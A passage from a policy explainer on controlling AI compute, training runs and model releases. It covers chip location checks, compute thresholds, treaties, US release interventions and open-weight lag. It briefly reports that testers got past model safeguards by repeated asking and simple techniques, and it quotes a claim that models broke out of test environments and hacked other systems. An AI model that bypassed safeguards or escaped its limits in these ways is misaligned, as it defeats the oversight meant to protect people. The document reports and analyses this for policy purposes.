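A patient buyer could still rent from several providers, each of which would see only an unsuspicious amount of computing. Providers could detect this by sharing customer lists with each other or with a regulator, but the lists would reveal which companies are planning large AI projects. For most of the rule, a provider needs to know only who the customer is and how much computing it rents, which is less sensitive than the work itself. The recommender exemption is more intrusive because someone has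 to confirm what the customer is using the chips for.

### Finding a chip by its delay

Customer checks do not help if the chip has left the data center. A location check can show that it has, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
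3. The server verifies the signature and measures the time t between sending and receiving.

The signal has gone to the chip and back in that time, so the chip's distance d cannot be more than

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true distance is probably less than 200.

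A busy network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. This suits export controls, because the owner wants to prove that the chip is still nearby. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometers away. A chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and at least 20 over fiber, so a reply within 5 milliseconds rules out China. The test is harder near a border, because the server has to be close to the chip and the network has to be fast.

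A smuggler could leave a decoy computer in Malaysia to receive the question, but forwarding it to the real chip in China would noticeably delay the reply. The decoy could avoid this delay only if it had a copy of the chip's secret key, so the check depends on how well the chip protects that key. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The regulator would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it went or whether it had broken.

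Basic location checks for AI chips need little new technology. Recent Nvidia chips already contain secret keys, and in December 2025 the company announced optional software that could help customers locate their chips. Somebody still has to run the servers for these checks, record who owns each chip and investigate any that don't respond. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips within six months of becoming law. It would also require exporters to report suspected diversion.

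Location checks would not stop rentals, because a chip in a Malaysian data center passes the check whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Governments that want to restrict both smuggling and renting need to check customers as well as locations.

### Chips that can refuse to work

Some proposals would build controls into the chips themselves. One design would let a chip run only with a valid digital license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew every few months, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its license expired. Another would limit fast connections to an approved group of chips, so that nobody could combine small batches into a large cluster. A chip might also keep a tamper-resistant record of how much computation it has done, which could help inspectors enforce a cap on training.

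These ideas are further from use than location checks. A smuggler who owns the chip can take it apart in a laboratory, so engineers would have to design protections into the silicon and have experts spend a long time trying to break them. Chips already in use could not get the new hardware. But if the world's AI compute kept growing at its recent pace, chips without the feature would provide only about 9 percent of it two years after all new chips began to include the feature.

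Nvidia opposes any remote means of disabling its chips. It argues that this would create a security risk, because anyone who stole a government's credentials could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories. Licenses that expire unless renewed reduce the danger of a single malicious command, but a failure at the licensing office could still turn off thousands of machines. A simple location check avoids this problem because it cannot disable the chips.

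Owners may also object to revealing where their chips are, but for most purposes a regulator needs to know only the country, and a location check can report just that. Distrust of the manufacturer is harder to overcome. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Publishing the location software for inspection would help, but customers cannot easily inspect the chip it runs on. If they think American chips send information to the US government, some will buy from Huawei when it has enough chips to sell.

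### Power, permits and moratoria

Local authorities can slow data centers without knowing anything about their chips or tenants. A large site needs planning permission and a grid connection, which a utility may take years to provide. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

American towns and counties have paused or refused data center projects, usually because residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted to pause new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, enough to run about 16,000 H100 chips, not counting cooling, but the governor vetoed the bill. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium that would last until there are laws to protect the public from AI's harms. The Trump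 administration, by contrast, issued an executive order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits.

Local pauses mostly move data center construction elsewhere. A training cluster can be anywhere with enough power, and 1,000 kilometers adds only about 10 milliseconds to a chatbot's reply. Singapore, for example, stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with strict limits. Developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were also cheaper. The pause helped create the offshore industry that the November 2026 rule is meant to control.

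Forcing developers to build elsewhere can still cause some delay. If local opposition kept a tenth of the world's AI compute from coming into service, and compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the remaining nine-tenths would grow to the original level in about a month. The delay would be shorter if developers found other sites for some of the chips. As long as memory is scarcer than buildings, a refused permit may not reduce the number of working chips at all.

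A national moratorium in the United States would have a larger effect, especially if the government also stopped the unused chips from going abroad. A ban on construction would start to have an effect within months, but a ban on new permits alone would take longer because many approved projects could still be finished. Under either ban, companies could put newer chips into existing buildings. If a B300 needs 2 kilowatts and an H100 needs 1.25, replacing H100s with B300s gives about 1.4 times as much 8-bit computing power for the same electricity.

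## Training runs

Location checks show where a chip is, but not what it is being used for. For anyone who wants to slow AI, the most important use is training a new model. A large training run takes months and a lot of money, and developers plan it well ahead, so a government has time to ask questions before the run starts.

### Checking before the model exists

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $220 million at the late-November 2026 rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300. This assumes that each chip averages 40 percent of its top speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 14,000 chips and would have to reserve them long before the run begins.

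Developers can also postpone a run. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Control is much harder once people can copy and run the finished model. The developer's staff can also use the model before its release, so a check at release may come too late. But a regulator who steps in before training has no model to test and has to judge the run by its plans, mainly by its compute.

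### Estimating training compute

Engineers use a rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

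DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

An inspector could check this estimate against the hardware. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported would give about 10^25 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, which matches the estimate if the chips averaged a third of that speed, as is plausible. A regulator who mistakenly multiplied by all 671 billion weights would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European Union's threshold.

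### From notification to a cap

The weakest intervention is notification, which only requires the developer to tell the government about a planned or completed run. Safety duties go further and require the developer to test and protect the model. Licensing requires the developer to wait for permission, and a cap forbids any developer from doing runs above a certain size.

Current laws impose only safety duties. The table compares their thresholds with those in a proposed treaty, using the same rental price and chip speed as before.

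| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Effect | Rental cost of a run this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Proposed treaty | Approval and monitoring | $22,000 |
| 10^24 | Proposed treaty | Ban | $2.2 million |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification and safety duties | $22 million |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Publication and reporting duties | $220 million |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. As Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, the Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament.

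California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

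New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these two laws and a newer one in Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

None of these laws lets an official stop a training run. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but the developer could still finish training it and use it internally.

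Licensing once had industry support. OpenAI publicly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, proposes basing licenses on compute. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency set a compute cap and lower it as algorithms improve.

### A treaty against large runs

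The strictest detailed proposal is a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It also underlies Barnett's account of how governments could lose the option to restrain AI. The treaty is meant to delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and control its executive council.

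The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models from 2025 exceeded the higher one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws.

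Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. An owner could therefore secretly complete a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one on a single unmonitored cluster.

Governments would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. If engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, fewer inspections would be needed.

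The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because better algorithms would gradually make dangerous training possible on small clusters and eventually on home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the usual threefold annual rate. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

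States that broke the rules would face sanctions first, and other states might eventually disrupt their AI projects by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not exist and suggest starting with transparency measures.

The treaty's weakest assumption may be that existing models are safe to keep running. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Developers have relied much more on AI for their research since 2025, so a treaty signed now might need those more invasive controls from the start.

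### Limits on the speed of progress

American lawmakers have begun to consider limits on how fast AI companies may advance. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which they were still drafting, according to a press release from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In it, Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Targeted News Service dates the draft text to December 2.

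The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI and with models that improve their successors. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

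A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce before a run than a limit on capabilities. Officials can calculate how much compute a plan requires, but even the developer does not know how capable the model will be. To enforce a capability limit, officials would have to test the model during training and order a halt if it improved too quickly. The draft would help by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

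A proposed bill would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times bigger by then. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

California may act sooner. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on December 7, 2026, the same day as a separate bill for an outright moratorium. From April 2027, SB 27 would limit the share of its compute that a very large developer could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The developer would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to help build the next one. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

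In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill might, "quite optimistically", cause a delay of a year or so. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so their estimate is unlikely to be too low. As a rough check, the arithmetic used for China's chips implies that halving a company's research compute would set it back about seven months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the law to include a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause but argues for "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. A short wait gives evaluators some time with the model and delays each generation by no more than the length of the wait.

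### Training that escapes the count

A compute threshold works best when a developer does nearly all of the computing in one large run at one site. Several recent developments have made this assumption less reliable.

**Distributed training.** In ordinary training, chips exchange updates every few seconds, so they need very fast connections. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing its changes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., Google, 2025) found that a well-tuned version scaled better with model size than ordinary training did.

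In the biggest public test of training over the internet, *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula, this took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a two-hundredth of the threshold in SB 53 but nearly half the amount the treaty bans. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days if they lost no time to communication. Distributed training is therefore a more immediate problem for a strict treaty than for current laws, which in any case count compute wherever it happens.

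Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight, so a cluster of that size can hold a model of at most 80 billion weights during training. DeepSeek-V3 would need more than eight times as much memory. Developers could split a model across sites, but the sites would have to communicate much more. Internet providers might also look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, though a competent developer could disguise them.

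**Reinforcement learning.** After pretraining, a developer can have a model attempt many problems and reward it for good answers. DeepSeek said turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about 5 percent of the $5.6 million it reported for V3. In the first experiment of this kind, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The cost has since grown. For V3.2 in December 2025, DeepSeek's spending on this stage exceeded 10 percent of its pretraining budget, and xAI indicated that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

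Lawmakers disagree about whether a threshold should include this later compute, and so do researchers. SB 53 includes it, which works when one company does all the training, but a second company could start from another's open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A run like DeepSeek's would fall far below that. The treaty would require approval for such a run, since 5 percent of V3's compute is roughly 16 times the treaty's approval threshold.

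**Distillation.** *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) trained an open-weight model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the number that the treaty would leave unmonitored. Those chips could have done at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, 1/400 of the treaty's lower threshold. No practical compute rule could catch a run this small, so only a worldwide cap on the stronger model that supplies the answers could prevent it.

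**Extra inference.** A model can also do better if it works on a problem for longer. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score from 50 to 57 percent on AIME 2024, the mathematics competition in DeepSeek's experiment, by making it continue when it would have stopped. But the compute required can rise quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 used 172 times as much compute to raise its score on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 75.7 to 87.5 percent. Barnett notes that if dangerous abilities require that much inference, only large clusters could provide it, which a strict regime would already be monitoring.

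### Companies, spending and tests

Because of these gaps, some researchers would rather regulate companies than models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the individual model a "decidedly suboptimal" target, since developers now combine several models with other software. A company-wide rule would cover a developer's experiments, small models and internal systems. Spending is also easier to audit than capability, and a high spending threshold would exempt universities and most startups.

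SB 27 would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies could use the compute condition as a loophole by doing their research with models just below 10^25 FLOP. These may already outperform the older, larger models that would still be available under a waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for developers below the compute threshold. Even then, a spending test would miss a small group that discovered a much cheaper method.

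Tests of dangerous abilities measure the danger more directly than compute does, but developers can run them only after at least part of the training, and testers may not think to look for the ability that matters. Barnett and colleagues rate compute thresholds as ready for use and capability thresholds as needing significant further work. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad capability tests to decide when to lower the compute threshold. For example, if a new model matched the previous leader with a third of the compute, the regulator could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level.

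Company spending therefore seems the better way to decide who should have continuing duties. Checks before a training run still need a compute threshold as their trigger, because only the planned compute is known at that point.

### Power, surveillance and defection

Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, so thresholds could protect the largest ones from competition. Current laws mostly avoid this, because a developer that can pay $220 million for a run can also afford to write a safety framework. A cap at 10^24 FLOP is more troubling, because companies with larger models could go on selling them while no newcomer could legally train a rival. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race would concentrate power far more, perhaps leaving superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't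 address the harm to startups shut out of today's market. Governments might have to regulate the existing companies' prices.

Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centers and track researchers. They would limit abuse with narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They add that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, and that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear publications. This defense is stronger for monitoring chips than for tracking researchers, because counting the operations in a data center reveals little about anyone's private life, while regular interviews about a scientist's ideas are intrusive even if few scientists have to attend them. Delay could make the problem worse, since governments would have to monitor smaller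 and smaller computers as algorithms improve.

A cap could also fail if one country refuses to join or secretly breaks it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible partly for this reason, and says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. They propose denying chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer advances to steal.

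Export controls do little against a member state that already has the chips. A government that took back control of 100,000 monitored H100s and ran them at 40 percent of top speed could pass the treaty's limit in about seven hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. Other countries would have to detect the breach and respond within weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would extend this warning time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so people could go on using the AI they already have.

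## Model release and the spread of weights

Governments that limit training hope to prevent dangerous models from being built. If a developer trains one anyway, the next chance to intervene is before its release, while a single company still holds the weights.

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen the safeguards when somebody gets around them, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. People can copy the file, run it on private machines without monitoring, and undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Refusals hardly slowed AISI's testers, who asked again a few times when the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro turned down a task, until it complied.

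Sharing weights with a select group is risky too. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Barnett thinks authorities might sometimes stop a small group from passing weights on but would struggle to verify that no further copies existed.

### Testing and staged access

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. Many other leading developers agreed to this in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank.

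AISI's tests of hacking ability illustrate what such a check involves. One set has 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and the model gets five attempts at each. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model has to break into without help. One range imitates a company with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

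The cyber ranges used for testing have no active defenders, so they can make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company. Testers can also miss abilities, because users often find better ways to draw them out. When that happens, a company can add safeguards to a model it runs itself, but not to copies of weights it has already published.

When a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can let defenders use the model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026, but withheld from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. Through Project Glasswing, trusted organizations used it to find more than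 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders a head start, but only until they publish the weights. On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the result is plausible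 because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

### The American interventions of June 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reported that a leaked draft had allowed 90 days. Participation was voluntary, and Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute.

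On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A company that cannot check every user's nationality can obey such a ban only by turning the model off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

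OpenAI then confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, also concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. It noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering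 the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

These events showed that a government can cut off access to a model almost overnight if the company still holds the weights. It is much harder to say what the government gained from the 19 days. Transformer criticized the order for lacking a formal test or agreed threshold, and without either, outsiders cannot judge whether the models were safer when they returned. The limited release of GPT-5.6 at least gave the vetted organizations a chance to prepare. Glasswing, which Anthropic started without a government order, is still the best-documented use of a delay.

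A secret, improvised system is also easy to abuse. Because the administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms, Transformer found it hard to tell whether the withdrawal was meant to address safety or to hurt the company. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a political tool. Stratfor worries that limits on American releases will help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

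### Approval by law

Three proposals in Congress would give release controls a clearer legal basis. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues explain that these two and the draft SAFE AI Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December 2026.

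Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait while officials decide, so a short-staffed regulator could hold up harmless models for months. If officials can only block a release, the developer can go ahead unless they act in time, so a short-staffed regulator would let more models through.

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to "recall" a model. A recall can remove a model from a company's servers, but not the copies of its weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

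### Protecting weights from theft

Release rules do not help if somebody steals the weights. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry a terabyte of weights in 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing data so that a thief can use only 10 megabits a second without raising an alarm, the transfer takes nine days. But a thief who could compress the weights to a tenth of their size, probably losing some quality, would need less than a day.

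Developers can also encrypt the weights and let fewer employees handle them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organization RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Software measures cannot stop every attack. Barnett notes that somebody with physical access to the hardware might recover weights by measuring it as it runs. The developer's own staff would find this easiest, which matters if a government has ordered the company not to use the model.

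How far stolen weights spread depends on who steals them. A state that stole a leading model would probably keep it secret, so the state would catch up with the leading developers but no one else would gain access. A criminal or activist who posted the weights online would make the model available to every attacker at once.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner named the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

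Toner's argument depends on the difference between the most advanced model and a fixed level of skill. Training the most advanced model takes larger and larger clusters, so export controls on chips can limit how many developers do it. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with an attack, and once somebody has trained one, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading ones within a year. Toner argues that to indefinitely prevent such a skill from spreading, a government would have to watch ever smaller computers and ever more people.

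She suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and that researchers could do so by warning of dangerous capabilities earlier. In 2025 she thought there had already been clear warning of models that help novices create known pathogens, and that preparations should therefore begin.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first public closed model to reach the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

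The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from GLM-5.3 that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). CAISI compared an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with American models.

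| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities compared | Approximate lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 at release, 3 by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 5 |

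Timing explains some of the differences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A capability slightly beyond Kimi's won't be available in an open-weight model until then. If new open-weight leaders came out every 60 days, each 64 days behind, the average capability would take about 64 + 60/2 = 94 days to appear in an open-weight model.

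The measured lag of open models behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, although Epoch AI's broader measure puts it half a year behind. In July, American and British government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 hacking tasks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off.

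The length of the defenders' head start on Mythos Preview's abilities is uncertain for the same reason. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues treat this as the end of the head start. But if Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

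### Limits on open release

A government could lengthen the buffer by banning developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. The White House left open-weight models out of its AI framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

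An American ban would not currently delay attackers, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3. If Chinese developers stopped publishing instead, attackers would have to rely on Ergo, and the lag would rise from 93 days to 177. Even a delay of about three months would therefore require China's cooperation.

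A ban could also conflict with the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech. The Supreme Court required such protections for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that censors had to decide quickly and go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film.

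Users would lose a good deal under a ban on open-weight models. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and a researcher can study how the model works. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A ban on only the most capable models would not affect small ones like this.

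Governments have few options after a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right choke points. Chips are the most obvious choke point, though running a model takes far fewer of them than training it.

### Preparing instead of restricting

Because the buffer is short, Toner would rather use it to strengthen defenses than try to extend it indefinitely. She suggests helping power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-driven attacks, and building the newest models into security software before attackers have equivalent models. She also lists DNA synthesis screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring as ways to guard against pandemics. She still supports keeping new models private for a while.

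Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions delay attackers' access to a capability by a few months at most. A longer delay would require limits on open weights and on paid access to closed models, and those limits would have to tighten as training became cheaper. Such a system would depend on a single choke point, so one technical breakthrough could defeat it. The damage would be worse if society had relied on the system instead of preparing.

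Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches for flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and to expand rewards for people who report flaws. They do not oppose every check on release, and they think voluntary testing, done well, could give defenders useful time.

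Some defenses take longer to put in place than the buffer lasts. Glasswing's users found more than 10,000 flaws, but somebody still has to write the fixes and deliver them to users. A published fix can help attackers until users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from fixes that its developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered. Mozilla could reduce that danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but a hospital cannot replace old equipment in three months.

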